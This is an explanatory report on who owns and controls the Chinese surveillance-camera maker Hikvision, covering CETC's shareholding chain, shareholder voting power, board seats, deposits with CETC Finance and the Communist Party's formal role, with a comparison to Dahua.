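# Who owns and controls Hikvision: CETC, the Communist Party and the US "Chinese military company" label

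## Who owns Hikvision

Hikvision (海康威视, in full Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology) makes surveillance cameras, video recorders and related software. The company registered in Hangzhou, in eastern China, on 30 November 2001, and its shares have traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange since May 2010. In its April 2026 results release, Hikvision reported 2025 revenue of RMB 92.51 billion (about $13 billion) and net profit of RMB 14.20 billion. In mid-October 2026 its market value was RMB 308.49 billion, the highest of any mainland-listed company from Zhejiang province, according to the local news report *海康威视前三季度净利同比大增近四成* (郑, 2026).

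People often conflate four claims about Hikvision: that the Chinese state owns it, that the state controls it, that the Communist Party helps run it, and that it is a military company, as the US Defense Department has labelled it. One can be true even if another is false. Ownership is the easiest to check because a listed company has to publish its largest shareholders. At the end of 2025, three bodies belonging to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) together held 41.97% of Hikvision's shares, which is by far the largest block but less than half.

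CETC is a central state-owned group that makes military and civilian electronics. It was founded in February 2002 and, according to Hikvision's 2025 annual report, controls 19 listed companies in China. A merger notice from Beijing's market regulator (北京市市场监督管理局, *经营者集中简易案件公示表*) lists the group's main businesses as electronic equipment, information networks, industrial foundations and cybersecurity. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) holds and supervises the central government's companies, including CETC, on behalf of the State Council, China's cabinet.

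### The founding, and how the state lost its majority

The state's stake goes back to the 52nd Research Institute (中电52所) in Hangzhou, which began in 1962 under the ministry then responsible for electronics and worked on computer peripherals. In a recruitment notice, 中电52所 (2015) still put computer data storage and retrieval at the centre of its work. The institute is legally a public institution, a state body with its own legal personality, not a company. Hu Yangzhong was an engineer there from 1989 until December 2001, then became a director and general manager of Hikvision, according to the company's *Board of Directors*. Hu is now its chairman.

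CETC inherited its stake in Hikvision along with the institute that held it. Hikvision registered three months before CETC existed, and the institute belonged to the Ministry of Information Industry until 2003, when it took CETC's name. *PRC Government Increases Hikvision Ownership*, an article in the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, credits CETC with creating Hikvision, which doesn't quite fit these dates.

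Private money was there too. It came from Gong Hongjia (龚虹嘉), an investor living in Hong Kong who became Hikvision's vice-chairman. The earliest shareholder table after the listing, in 海康威视's *2010年半年度报告* (2010), the company's half-year report, makes it possible to work back towards the original split. Just before the listing Hikvision had 450 million shares:

- The 52nd Research Institute held 48.45%.
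- Gong held 27.55%.
- Weixun, an investment company through which Hu and other managers held their shares, had 14.25%.
- Kangpu, a similar vehicle whose legal representative was Gong's wife, Chen Chunmei, had 4.75%.
- Zhejiang Orient, which the table classes as a non-state company, had 5%.

If Zhejiang Orient came in by buying new shares, its purchase would have diluted every other holder equally. Removing its 5% and dividing the other holdings by 0.95 gives exactly 51%, 29%, 15% and 5%. Such round figures are unlikely to be an accident. They suggest that the company began with 51% in state hands and 49% in private hands, and that part of the private share later went to the managers. If so, the state had already lost its majority before the public could buy shares.

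The state's share fell further when Hikvision listed in May 2010. The company sold 50 million new shares at RMB 68 each, which cut every existing holder's percentage by a tenth and left the institute with 43.6%. The institute also transferred 5 million shares to the National Council for Social Security Fund, the state's pension reserve, which reduced its stake to 42.61%. In the listing letter, the sponsoring bank, 招商证券 (China Merchants Securities), named the institute as controlling shareholder and CETC as the "actual controller", the term in Chinese securities disclosure for whoever can ultimately direct a company.

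Since the 2010 listing, the CETC side's stake has fallen slightly, while the private founders' stake has fallen much further. At the listing, Gong, Weixun and Kangpu together held 41.9% of Hikvision, almost as much as the institute. By May 2013 Gong had cut a personal stake of 24.8% to 19.69%, selling in block trades to raise money for personal use, according to the disclosure *杭州海康威视数字技术股份有限公司简式权益变动报告书* (龚, 2013). Gong's stake was 15.01% in September 2017 and 10.50% at the end of 2025. The state's lead over the founders has grown from less than one percentage point at the listing to more than twenty.

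### The chain from SASAC down

CETC rearranged its holding in 2013. Until then the institute owned the shares, 42.42% of the company by that point, so a publicly funded research body was running a business far larger than itself. CETC wanted a subsidiary group for "security electronics", with Hikvision at its core. In June 2013 it ordered the institute to transfer 40.42% of Hikvision to Zhejiang Haikang Group free of charge, and SASAC approved the transfer that October. The terms are in 中电52所's *杭州海康威视数字技术股份有限公司简式权益变动报告书* (2013), the institute's disclosure to the exchange. The institute kept the remaining 2% but only the right to dividends on those shares, and the other shareholder rights passed to Haikang Group.

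Haikang Group, now called CETHIK Group, is Hikvision's largest and controlling shareholder. It was a subsidiary of the institute until July 2013, when CETC took it over directly. IPVM reported in *Hikvision PRC Government Owner CETHIK* (2017) that Hikvision made up about 90% of CETHIK's revenue and profit in 2016, and concluded that CETHIK was little more than Hikvision. The figure is a fair guide to CETHIK's business but doesn't measure its stake in Hikvision, because a parent company books all of a controlled subsidiary's revenue even when outsiders hold most of the shares. CETHIK also has stakes in other listed companies, including 47.16% of the lens maker Phoenix Optical.

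With the 2013 disclosure for the upper links and the 2025 annual report for the last one, the main chain runs:

**SASAC → 100% of CETC → 100% of CETHIK → 37.28% of Hikvision**

CETC also has two shorter ownership links to Hikvision, one through its investment arm, CETC Investment Holdings, and the other through the 52nd Research Institute, which still has its small stake.

An extra layer of companies dilutes the state's ownership only if outside investors hold part of a company in the chain, and on the 2013 figures none did between SASAC and CETHIK. Ownership is diluted further below Hikvision, which owns 48% of EZVIZ, a listed maker of smart-home cameras. CETHIK's 37.28% stake in Hikvision therefore gives it an indirect interest of 17.89% in EZVIZ (37.28% of 48%).

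### The shareholders at the end of 2025

Hikvision's 2025 annual report lists its ten largest shareholders at 31 December and notes which of them act in concert. Chinese takeover rules count such shareholders as one holder, so the totals below combine their holdings. Shareholders can qualify by agreeing to vote together, but family ties can also be enough. Gong's filing of September 2017, 龚 (2017), states that Gong had no agreement with the Pukang partnership, but that the rules treated the two as acting in concert because Chen Chunmei, a member of Gong's family, owned 80% of the partnership.

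| Holder | Shares | Percentage |
|---|---:|---:|
| CETHIK | 3,416,996,509 | 37.28% |
| CETC Investment Holdings | 248,366,268 | 2.71% |
| 52nd Research Institute | 180,775,044 | 1.97% |
| **CETC bloc** | **3,846,137,821** | **41.97%** |
| Gong Hongjia | 962,504,814 | 10.50% |
| Pukang partnership | 182,510,174 | 1.99% |
| **Gong and Pukang** | **1,145,014,988** | **12.49%** |
| Weixun partnership | 450,795,176 | 4.92% |
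| Hu Yangzhong | 155,996,477 | 1.70% |
| **Hu and Weixun** | **606,791,653** | **6.62%** |
| Perseverance (a Shanghai fund manager) | 257,000,000 | 2.80% |
| China Life | 176,835,554 | 1.93% |
| Central Huijin | 64,700,691 | 0.71% |
| All other shareholders | 3,068,390,843 | 33.48% |
| **Total** | **9,164,871,550** | **100%** |

The CETC bloc holds more than three times as many shares as the next-largest group and about twice as many as the two founders' groups combined. Shareholders outside the top ten own a third of the company.

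海康威视's *2026年三季度报告* (2026), the third-quarter report, has a newer table, for 30 September 2026. The CETC bloc, Gong's group and Hu's group each held the same number of shares as nine months before, and the company's total number of shares had not changed, so their percentages are unchanged. The institute has now pledged 90 million of its shares, about half, as security, while CETHIK's earlier pledge of 50 million is gone. Pledged shares still belong to the holder unless the lender enforces the pledge.

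### Why the published figures differ

Press reports put the state's stake at 37% to 42%, mostly because they count different CETC bodies. CETHIK alone holds 37.28%. Adding the institute's stake brings the total to 39.26%, adding CETC Investment's instead brings it to 39.99%, and adding both brings it to 41.97%. The correct figure for the state's holding through CETC is 41.97%, since the three declare that they act together. The 37.28% figure is correct only for CETHIK's own stake.

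The date also matters, because the percentage can change even when CETC does nothing. CETHIK's share rose from 36.93% to 37.28% in 2025, but most of that increase didn't come from buying shares.

| Step in 2025 | CETHIK's shares | All shares | CETHIK's percentage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start of the year | 3,410,150,909 | 9,233,198,326 | 36.93% |
| After CETHIK's purchases, to 8 April | 3,416,996,509 | 9,233,198,326 | 37.01% |
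| After Hikvision cancelled shares, 4 September | 3,416,996,509 | 9,164,871,550 | 37.28% |

CETHIK spent RMB 200 million on 6.8 million shares, which added 0.07 percentage points to its stake. Hikvision spent RMB 2.03 billion buying back 68.3 million shares on the open market, then cancelled them. Because fewer shares remained, CETHIK's stake rose by another 0.28 points. The cancellation also raised the percentage held by every other shareholder who had not sold. Gong's personal holding rose from 10.42% to 10.50%, though Gong bought no shares.

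On 18 October 2024, CETHIK and CETC Investment gave notice that they would buy Hikvision shares, and Hikvision's chairman proposed the buyback, citing confidence in the company's prospects. CETC Investment bought 3.2 million shares for RMB 100 million.

CETC had stepped in like this before. On 24 October 2018, after the share price had fallen 40% from its March peak, Hikvision announced that CETC Investment had bought about $4 million of Hikvision shares and would buy $21 million to $42 million over the following six months. IPVM reported this as the government increasing its ownership, which was true, but the whole plan came to roughly 0.1% of the company at most, based on IPVM's figure of $36 billion for its market value. The plan served to signal to other investors that the parent company supported the stock. Christopher Balding, an economist whom IPVM consulted, called such purchases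 "relatively standard operating procedure" in a falling market.

### State-owned, state-controlled or state-invested

Whether this makes Hikvision "state-owned" depends on which of three definitions one uses. In the strict sense, the state holds all or most of a company's shares. CETC and CETHIK both qualify. In a broader sense, the term includes state-controlled companies, where the state can decide what the company does even if outside shareholders hold a majority. In the loosest sense, it includes the many listed companies in China that have state bodies among their shareholders, with no more say than any other investor of that size.

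Hikvision has relied on the third description. IPVM's *Hikvision comes clean on communist ownership* quotes an interview in which a company representative said that state-owned enterprises own only part of Hikvision, that private and foreign investors also own shares, and that equating such enterprises with the government is too simple. The first two points are accurate, and 58% of the shares are outside the CETC bloc. The claim that state-owned enterprises shouldn't be equated with the government is harder to accept here, because a government commission owns all of the parent group. The description also leaves out how unevenly the shares are spread. The CETC bloc holds 42%, while the other shareholders are one with 12%, another with 7% and hundreds of thousands of small ones. That puts it in a very different position from a state fund with 1%. Hikvision is not majority state-owned, and whether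 it is state-controlled depends on votes and board seats.

Two shareholders in the table fit the third description. Central Huijin is a state investment company that holds shares in many Chinese firms, and China Life is a state-controlled insurer that holds its Hikvision shares through one of its insurance products. Neither has declared that it acts in concert with CETC or behaved like a strategic owner. China Life bought 170 million Hikvision shares during 2025, nearly its whole position, and by September 2026 had cut its stake to 1.39%. Central Huijin had by then dropped out of the top ten shareholders. The broadest count of state money would add both to the CETC bloc, for a total of 44.6% at the end of 2025, still less than half.

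## How a 42% stake gives control

A shareholder can control a Chinese company without owning a majority of its shares. The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines a controlling shareholder as one that owns more than 50% of the shares, or that owns less but has enough votes to exert a major influence on shareholders' decisions. The actual controller, who ultimately directs the company, can do so through investment, an agreement or some other arrangement.

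The securities regulator's takeover rules put a number on this. As a 2025 training handout on securities law sets out, an investor controls a listed company if any one of these is true:

- It owns more than 50% of the shares.
- It controls more than 30% of the votes.
- It has enough votes to choose at least half of the board.
- It has enough votes to exert a major influence on shareholder resolutions.
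- The regulator recognises some other basis for control.

The CETC bloc comfortably passes the 30% test, and so does CETHIK alone. But any holder above 30% passes, even one that has never used the power its stake gives it.

Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* uses both legal terms, naming CETHIK as the controlling shareholder and CETC as the actual controller. It classes CETC as a "central state-owned assets management agency". In September 2025, Hikvision met investors at a CETC event for the listed companies that the group controls.

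### What the bloc can pass and block

A 42% stake can be a majority of the votes cast, because many small shareholders don't vote. Holders of 5,946,751,991 shares, or 64.89% of the total, voted at the annual meeting of 8 May 2026, according to Hikvision's *2025 Annual General Meeting Resolution Announcement* (2026). If the whole CETC bloc voted, its 3,846,137,821 shares made up 64.7% of the votes.

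It almost certainly took part. The announcement gives a separate count for "minority shareholders", which excludes directors, senior managers and anyone holding 5% or more, alone or with others. Subtracting that count from the total leaves eight voters with 5,597,983,084 shares. That is exactly the combined year-end holding of CETHIK, CETC Investment, the 52nd Research Institute, Gong Hongjia, the Pukang partnership, Hu Yangzhong, the Weixun partnership and the general manager, Xu Peng.

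An ordinary resolution, such as one approving the accounts or a dividend, needs more than half of the votes cast, so the bloc could have passed one alone. Changing the articles of association, raising or cutting capital, merging, splitting up or dissolving the company requires a special resolution, which needs two thirds of the votes cast. The bloc was about 118 million shares short of that, or 1.3% of the company, and either founder's group could have made up the difference. The bloc can also defeat any special resolution, even if every shareholder votes, because it holds more than a third of the shares.

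Turnout determines how close the bloc comes to two thirds of the votes cast. It was 65.75% in May 2024 (Hikvision's *2023年年度股东大会决议公告*, 2024), 62.31% in August (Hikvision's *2024年第一次临时股东大会决议公告*, 2024) and 68.43% in December (Hikvision's *2024年第二次临时股东大会决议公告*, 2024). The table applies the bloc's current stake to each meeting's turnout.

| Meeting | Turnout | CETC bloc's share of votes, at its present stake |
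|---|---:|---:|
| May 2024 | 65.75% | 63.8% |
| August 2024 | 62.31% | 67.3% |
| December 2024 | 68.43% | 61.3% |
| May 2026 | 64.89% | 64.7% |

The bloc would lose its majority of the votes cast only if turnout rose above about 84%. If turnout fell below about 63%, it would have two thirds by itself. At the August 2024 shareholder meeting, its stake was slightly smaller, so it had just under two thirds of the votes, but a change to the articles still passed with 99.98%.

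### Where the votes don't count in full

Hikvision shareholders must abstain from voting on deals in which they have a conflict of interest. Excluding the CETC bloc, about 2.1 billion shares were voted in May 2026, and Gong and the Pukang partnership held 54.5% of them. At that turnout, a private investor rather than the state would have had the deciding vote on a deal with CETC. But only larger deals go to the shareholders. The board decides the rest, and directors with ties to CETC abstain there.

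Hikvision elects its board by cumulative voting. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and a shareholder can put all of those votes on one candidate, according to *关于召开2024年第一次临时股东大会的通知* (2024), the notice for the August 2024 election. This helps minority shareholders win some seats even when one holder has a majority.

Cumulative voting wouldn't stop CETC from winning most of the board seats. A bloc with a share *p* of the votes can guarantee itself the largest whole number of seats below *p* × (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of seats being filled. Hikvision holds one ballot for five ordinary directors and another for four independent directors. With 64.7% of the votes, the formula gives 3.88 and 3.23, so the CETC bloc could guarantee itself three seats in each ballot even if everyone else voted together against it. Those six seats would be a majority of the ten-member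 board, which has nine directors elected by shareholders and one elected by staff.

The August 2024 board election was uncontested, with five candidates for five seats and four for the other four. Each received votes equal to at least 97.4% of the shares at the meeting, though the figure among smaller shareholders was 68% to 70%. The outgoing board had nominated all nine candidates by 9 votes to 0, according to its July 2024 notice. The notice doesn't record who first suggested the names, so it is not evidence that CETC picked them.

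### The ten directors

Hikvision had ten directors at the end of 2025. The annual report gives their careers and pay, and the July 2024 notice adds some earlier posts.

| Director | Role | Links to CETC or Hikvision | Pay from Hikvision in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Hu Yangzhong | Chairman | 52nd Research Institute, 1989–2001; CETHIK director, 2013–2022 | RMB 2.99 million |
| Xu Peng | General manager | 52nd Research Institute, 1998–2004; Hikvision since then | RMB 3.45 million |
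| Fu Baijun | Director | Holds a Party post at CETHIK; former Hikvision senior manager | None |
| Xu Lixing | Director | CETHIK's chief accountant; earlier the chief accountant of two CETC institutes | None |
| Wang Qiuchao | Director | Lawyer in private practice | RMB 300,000 |
| Wu Xiaobo | Independent director | Management professor | RMB 300,000 |
| Hu Ruimin | Independent director | Computer scientist; first dean of Hikvision's research institute, 2010–2016 | RMB 300,000 |
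| Lv Changjiang | Independent director | Accounting professor | RMB 300,000 |
| Tan Xiaofen | Independent director | Finance professor | RMB 300,000 |
| Wang Dan | Employee director | Hikvision hardware manager; joined in 2004 | RMB 320,000 from September |

Only two of the ten directors, Fu Baijun and Xu Lixing, held posts at CETHIK, and companies related to Hikvision paid them. That is a small share of the board for a shareholder with nearly two thirds of the votes. Xu sits on the audit committee and the nomination committee, which vets candidates for director and senior management. Each committee has three members, and the other two are independent directors. Fu is on the risk and compliance committee, and the strategy committee has no current CETHIK officer.

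The presence of the institute's former engineers at Hikvision is weaker evidence of CETC's influence, because Hu Yangzhong left the institute in 2001 and Xu Peng left in 2004, and both built their careers at Hikvision. Hu's later seat on the board of CETHIK, Hikvision's parent, is stronger evidence. From December 2013 to April 2022, Hu was both Hikvision's general manager and a CETHIK director, according to Hikvision's board page.

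Hu Ruimin's independence is also open to question, but because of a tie to Hikvision's management rather than to CETC. The formal test covers only the previous twelve months for most such ties, and Hu had left the research institute more than eight years before the 2024 election.

Hikvision's board met four times in 2025 and approved 45 proposals, according to the company's *2025 Board of Directors Work Report* (2026). The annual report records no objection from any director. This agreement is hard to interpret because the directors may have settled their differences before the meetings or had little to disagree about.

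### The change of chairman in 2024

CETHIK's hold on the board used to be more visible. Chen Zongnian, a former head of the 52nd Research Institute, chaired both CETHIK and Hikvision, according to an older version of Hikvision's board page. On 2 August 2024 shareholders elected a new board without Chen. The new board unanimously chose Hu Yangzhong as chairman and promoted Xu Peng to general manager. Two senior managers, Wu Weiqi and Jin Duo, stepped down at the same time, Yicai Global reported.

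The 2025 annual report still lists Chen as the head of CETHIK. Hikvision and CETHIK no longer share a chairman, but CETHIK kept its shares and therefore its power to elect the next board.

CETHIK lost another seat in September 2025, when shareholders abolished Hikvision's supervisory board, a separate body that monitored the directors and managers. One of its three members was Huang Xing, who ran CETHIK's supervision and audit department. According to Hikvision's *Governance Structure*, the audit committee of the board of directors took over its duties. CETHIK's chief accountant already sat on that committee. The revised Company Law lets companies replace their supervisory boards in this way, and the securities regulator told listed companies to do so by January 2026.

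### Deposits with CETC's finance company

Hikvision also keeps some of its cash with CETC Finance, a group company founded in 2012 that takes deposits from CETC companies and lends to them. CETC Finance is a licensed non-bank institution under China's financial regulator, according to Hikvision's *Risk Assessment Report on Conducting Financial Services Business*.

| Service in 2025 | Limit | Amount |
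|---|---:|---:|
| Hikvision's deposits | RMB 17.5 billion on any day | RMB 6.30 billion at year-end |
| Loans to Hikvision | RMB 5 billion | RMB 487 million at year-end |
| Hikvision's loans to its own subsidiaries, made through CETC Finance | RMB 6 billion | RMB 4.04 billion over the year |

Hikvision's deposits with its parent's finance company grew from RMB 4.00 billion to RMB 6.30 billion during 2025 and ended the year at about thirteen times its borrowing from that company. The deposits earned 0.1% to 1.75% interest, while the loans cost 2.11% to 2.80%. Hikvision is therefore a net supplier of money to the finance company, which benefits CETC but not other shareholders, although the money still belongs to Hikvision and can be withdrawn.

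As safeguards, the deposits and loans have limits, and Hikvision has to publish assessments of CETC Finance's risks. When the board voted on one of these assessments in August 2024, Fu Baijun and Xu Lixing abstained and the other seven directors approved it, according to the meeting notice. Xu's abstention mattered because Xu was then a supervisor of CETC Finance as well as CETHIK's chief accountant. Xu left that post in June 2025 and became a director of CETC Finance in March 2026.

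### Does CETC run the business?

Hikvision says that CETC is a shareholder and doesn't run the company. In the interview that IPVM quotes, Jeffrey He, then the head of its North American business, added of the other shareholders, "We are responsible to those shareholders as well." This is legally correct, since directors owe their duties to the company and not to the shareholders who elected them. But the other shareholders can't outvote CETC at normal turnout, so the duty to them does little to reduce CETC's power.

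The annual report describes Hikvision's research, purchasing, production and sales as independent of CETHIK. It reports no improper interference in business decisions or appointments, and states that senior managers work only for Hikvision and take no pay from CETHIK. In 2013 CETHIK promised to maintain this separation, including separate finance staff and bank accounts, but the promise allowed Hikvision's managers to sit on CETHIK's board, as Hu did.

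These are the company's own statements, and listed companies in China routinely make them. The trading figures are better evidence, and they show that Hikvision doesn't depend on CETC as a supplier or a customer. In 2025 Hikvision bought RMB 2.31 billion worth of goods and services from CETC companies and institutes, 4.8% of its purchases of that kind. It sold them RMB 207 million worth, 0.2% of comparable sales.

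IPVM argued in 2017 that the claim of independence was deceptive because CETHIK reported Hikvision's revenue as its own, thanked "more than 20,000 serving staff" who were mostly Hikvision's, and had the same chairman as Hikvision. A parent reports a subsidiary's revenue as its own only if it controls the subsidiary, so the revenue is good evidence of control, but not of who manages the business. The thanks to staff show how CETHIK saw the group, but not who gave the staff orders. The shared chairman was IPVM's best evidence that CETHIK had a direct role in running Hikvision, but the two companies stopped sharing a chairman in 2024.

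The two sides are partly talking about different powers. CETC can decide most of the board's membership and block major changes. It also has a say in who becomes general manager, because the board appoints and dismisses that person. That is control under Chinese law, and the evidence for it is strong. The evidence also suggests that Hikvision's own executives handle daily management. Hu Yangzhong was general manager from 2001 to 2024, and Xu Peng had worked there for twenty years before taking over. The filings contain no example of CETHIK choosing Hikvision's products, customers or prices, though they wouldn't necessarily record an informal instruction. Managers who know that one shareholder can replace the board also have a reason to consider that shareholder's wishes without being instructed.

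## What the Communist Party's role is

CETC has power over Hikvision because it holds shares. The Communist Party has a separate route into Chinese companies, both state and private, through organisations made up of the Party members who work there. How much say these organisations have over the business depends on which rules apply.

At a minimum, the Company Law allows the Party to set up an organisation in a company in line with the Party's constitution, and requires the company to provide the conditions for its activities. These provisions give the organisation no vote on business matters. In companies that the state funds and controls, the law also gives the Party organisation a leading role and provides for it to discuss major business decisions. It is less clear that this second rule covers companies like Hikvision, which the state holds only through other companies.

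### The rules for state-owned enterprises

The Party's own rules are more detailed. In 2017 the Party amended its constitution to give its committees in state-owned enterprises a "leading role", where previously they had been a "political core". Shao Qi and Lü Lizhi examine this change in *新时代国有企业党组织职能演变解析*. On 30 December 2019 the Party's Central Committee issued the *Regulations on the Work of Grassroots Organizations of State-owned Enterprises*, which set out how the leading role works in practice.

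Under these regulations, a state-owned enterprise with at least 100 Party members sets up a Party committee, usually of five to nine people. The committee elects its secretary, and the Party organisation above it must approve the choice. A central group such as CETC can also appoint the Party head of a company directly beneath it. Party work usually has a budget of about 1% of the previous year's wage bill.

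The committee has several ways to influence the business:

- It must discuss major matters before the board or the managers decide them. These include strategy, restructuring, the general direction of large investments, and important internal rules.
- Its members can join the board and management, and directors and managers who are Party members can join the committee. The Party secretary is normally also the chairman, and a general manager who is a Party member is normally deputy secretary.
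- It oversees the selection of the company's leaders.

The board still makes the formal decision. But Party committee members who sit on the board or in management must carry out the Party organisation's decisions. If they make up most of the board, the committee can in effect settle a question before the board meets. One or two committee members on a board of ten couldn't do that alone.

### Whether those rules reach Hikvision

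The regulations apply to Hikvision only in a weaker form. They apply in full to companies that the state owns outright or has under its "absolute control", which normally means it holds more than half of the capital. Companies where the state has "relative control" and real power over the business are told to follow the regulations by reference (参照), which means using them as a model but adapting them to their circumstances. Hikvision belongs in this second group because the CETC bloc holds 41.97% of it.

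CETC and CETHIK have no such leeway, because the state wholly owns both. CETHIK's Party committee therefore has to discuss major decisions before CETHIK's board does. Those decisions could well include how CETHIK votes its Hikvision shares and whom it wants on Hikvision's board, so the Party can have a say in Hikvision through CETHIK even if Hikvision's own Party committee is weak.

Two other sets of rules are less specific. In December 2020 SASAC and the Ministry of Finance issued rules that make the Party's overall leadership a principle for drafting state-owned enterprises' articles of association. These rules cover state-controlled companies as well as wholly owned ones, but only those that SASAC or a similar body supervises, and SASAC holds Hikvision only indirectly. One article of the April 2026 draft revision of the state assets law would uphold Party leadership in managing and supervising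 state assets, but it does not single out companies in Hikvision's position.

### The articles of association

The 2019 regulations require state-owned enterprises to write the Party committee's powers into their articles of association, including its right to discuss major matters first. The July 2026 articles of CETC Digital Technology, another listed company that carries CETC's name, include a chapter on its Party organisation.

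Hikvision's articles of association have no chapter on the Party. The company's notice of September 2025 compares the old and new wording, and its headings and text account for all twelve chapters of the revised version. These cover subjects such as shares, shareholders, directors, managers, accounts, labour and notices. The amendments don't add or change a Party clause, but the notice reproduces only the articles that changed, so a short older clause could still exist among the rest.

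Holders of 67.73% of Hikvision's shares voted on the revision on 23 September 2025, according to FilingReader's *Hikvision shareholders approve dividend, governance reforms at EGM* (2025). At that turnout, the CETC bloc would have needed about 292 million more votes to insert a Party clause by itself.

One of the amendments apparently allows Hikvision's senior managers to hold Party posts at CETHIK. The old articles barred people from senior management if they held any post at the controlling shareholder or actual controller other than director or supervisor. The new wording bars them only if they hold another "administrative" post (行政职务) there, and Chinese organisations usually distinguish administrative posts from Party posts. The change probably reflects the securities regulator's guidelines for listed companies, on which Hikvision partly based the revision, rather than a plan to make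 such an appointment.

### Who holds which Party post

Published accounts often name the wrong company when they report someone's Party post. The best evidence for Chen Zongnian's post is Hikvision's 2015 annual report, quoted in IPVM's *Hikvision Exec Shiliang Pu Is PRC Ministry of Public Security (MPS) Leader* (2016).

| Person | Party post | Company posts |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Zongnian | Party secretary of CETHIK, in the 2015 annual report | Chairman of CETHIK and head of the 52nd Research Institute at that time; chairman of Hikvision until August 2024 |
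| Fu Baijun | Deputy secretary of CETHIK's Party committee, on the likeliest reading of the 2025 annual report | Director of Hikvision |

*Hikvision: The Dilemma of a Surveillance Company*, by Qiongyi Chen of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, places Chen Zongnian's Party post at CETC, one level too high. It also calls Chen Zongnian Hikvision's chief executive, although Hu Yangzhong was the general manager at the time. IPVM has placed the post one level too low, describing Chen Zongnian as the head of Hikvision's own Party organisation.

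IPVM's version could be true, since one person can hold both posts, but Chen's chairmanship of Hikvision doesn't prove it. The 2019 regulations normally combine the posts of chairman and Party secretary. However, when a leader of the parent company chairs the subsidiary, the general manager or somebody else can be Party secretary. This exception fits Chen, who led CETHIK while chairing Hikvision.

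Chen also joined the National People's Congress in 2018, according to *China-Leadership*, a profile from the Indian research centre CCAS. The congress is China's national legislature, not a Party body. A seat there is a mark of political standing but gives a deputy no authority over a company.

Fu Baijun is the more relevant case today, because Chen has left Hikvision's board. The English version of Hikvision's 2025 annual report lists Fu as "Deputy Secretary of the Committee" at CETHIK. The title doesn't include the word "Party", but in a Chinese state-owned company a committee with a secretary and deputy secretaries is nearly always the Party committee.

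Fu is therefore very likely a Party official at the parent company who also has one of ten votes on Hikvision's board. The two roles could conflict, since Hikvision's directors owe their duties to Hikvision itself. Under Hikvision's revised articles, a controlling shareholder that instructs a director to harm the company shares liability for the damage. It is not known whether CETHIK's Party committee has ever told Fu how to vote on Hikvision's board.

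### The visits by Xi and SASAC

Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, visited Hikvision in May 2015. Qiongyi Chen dates the visit to October 2017, but that cannot be right, because in September 2018 a SASAC vice-chairman referred to the visit at Hikvision's headquarters and praised the company's work over the "past three years" in carrying out Xi's instructions.

The date matters because Qiongyi Chen links the visit to the RMB 1.8 billion in government subsidies that followed soon afterwards. That was only RMB 13 million, or about 0.7%, more than in the previous year, so even with the right date, the subsidies would be poor evidence that Xi's visit brought the company money.

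The SASAC visit is more informative about the Party. IPVM's *PRC Government Praises Hikvision For Following Xi Jinping* dates it to 12 September without giving a year. The year was apparently 2018, since the article mentions the end of China's presidential term limits that March and the US ban on federal purchases of Hikvision equipment, which also happened in 2018. The vice-chairman told the company that "the party's leadership is integrated into the corporate governance structure", praised the leading role of its Party committee and urged the company to let Party work guide its choice of personnel. SASAC later deleted the passages about Hikvision's loyalty to Xi from its press release but kept those about the Party.

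This is the strongest public statement that the Party has a role in Hikvision's governance, and it comes from the body at the top of the ownership chain. That body was also running the campaign to strengthen the Party in state-owned companies, so its officials had a strong incentive to present a successful company as a model of the campaign. The remarks used the campaign's stock phrases and gave no example of a decision that the Party committee had changed.

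### The comparison with Dahua

Having a Party committee with the company's leader as its secretary does not mean that the Party runs a company. Dahua, Hikvision's main Chinese rival, has the same arrangement and is under private control. Its founder, Fu Liquan (no known connection to Fu Baijun), owned 36% of the shares in 2019, by far the largest holding. IPVM's *Dahua CEO Is Communist Party Secretary* (2021) reported that he was also Dahua's chief executive and the secretary of its Party committee. In a December 2018 speech, he endorsed the slogan "always follow the Party" and credited Dahua's success to the Party's leadership.

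Dahua told IPVM that this was normal in China and that Microsoft and Ford also had Party representatives in senior positions there. It compared the speech to American chief executives praising a president. IPVM replied that American executives can criticise their government safely, while the property developer Ren Zhiqiang received an 18-year prison sentence after criticising China's handling of Covid. IPVM is right about that difference, but the pressure it describes applies to all Chinese companies and doesn't show that a Party secretary at Dahua makes business decisions on the Party's behalf.

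Displays of loyalty are also a poor guide to the Party's role in a company. For the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic in 2019, Dahua posted a video of staff wearing hammer-and-sickle pins, according to IPVM's *Dahua Celebrates PRC 70th Wearing Communist Party Hammer and Sickle*. Hikvision posted no such video, although CETHIK held a celebration where people sang that there would be no new China without the Communist Party. Willy Lam, a historian whom IPVM consulted, suggested that private bosses profess loyalty partly because they hope the Party will then send fewer officials into their companies.

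The two companies differ in where their leader's power comes from. Fu Liquan would still have owned 36% of Dahua without his Party post. Chen Zongnian chaired Hikvision as the head of its state-owned parent, CETHIK, and CETC, the group above CETHIK, can assign CETHIK's Party secretary. A Party post at CETHIK therefore matters more than a similar post at Dahua, mainly because CETHIK has the votes to elect most of Hikvision's board.

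### Do Party clauses change decisions?

*Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) examines the charter amendments on the Party's role that listed non-financial Chinese companies adopted between 2015 and 2018. SASAC published a template of ten provisions for these amendments in 2017. Some are symbolic, such as a reference to the Party's constitution. Others give the Party committee a say in major decisions, or have the same people hold Party and company posts.

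The policy was mandatory for the listed state-owned companies, but about 10% of them adopted none of the provisions. Adoption varied widely among state-owned companies, most of all for provisions on appointments. Nearly 6% of private companies adopted some provisions even though the policy didn't apply to them. They mostly chose symbolic ones, and adoption was most common where directors or chief executives had political connections. Lin and Milhaupt concluded that these private companies were mainly signalling loyalty without giving the Party a formal role in governance.

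Hikvision has large outside shareholders, and there are two layers of companies between it and SASAC. Both features were associated with lower adoption of Party clauses among state-owned companies. SCCEI's *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, a Stanford research brief, similarly reports that the companies that complied tended to have more direct state ownership. These features help explain why Hikvision has no Party chapter, which is unusual for a state-controlled company. The study ended before the 2019 regulations, so more companies may have added clauses since.

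According to Lin and Milhaupt, Party committees in state-owned groups were already handling appointments and promotions before anyone wrote them into charters, so a missing clause doesn't mean that the Party is absent. The presence of a clause doesn't prove that the Party's interference is harmful either. According to a later study of 3,537 listed companies, which its author summarised on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2021), Party monitoring might benefit state-owned companies by restraining managers who would otherwise run them in their own interest, though outside shareholders and the managers might not welcome it.

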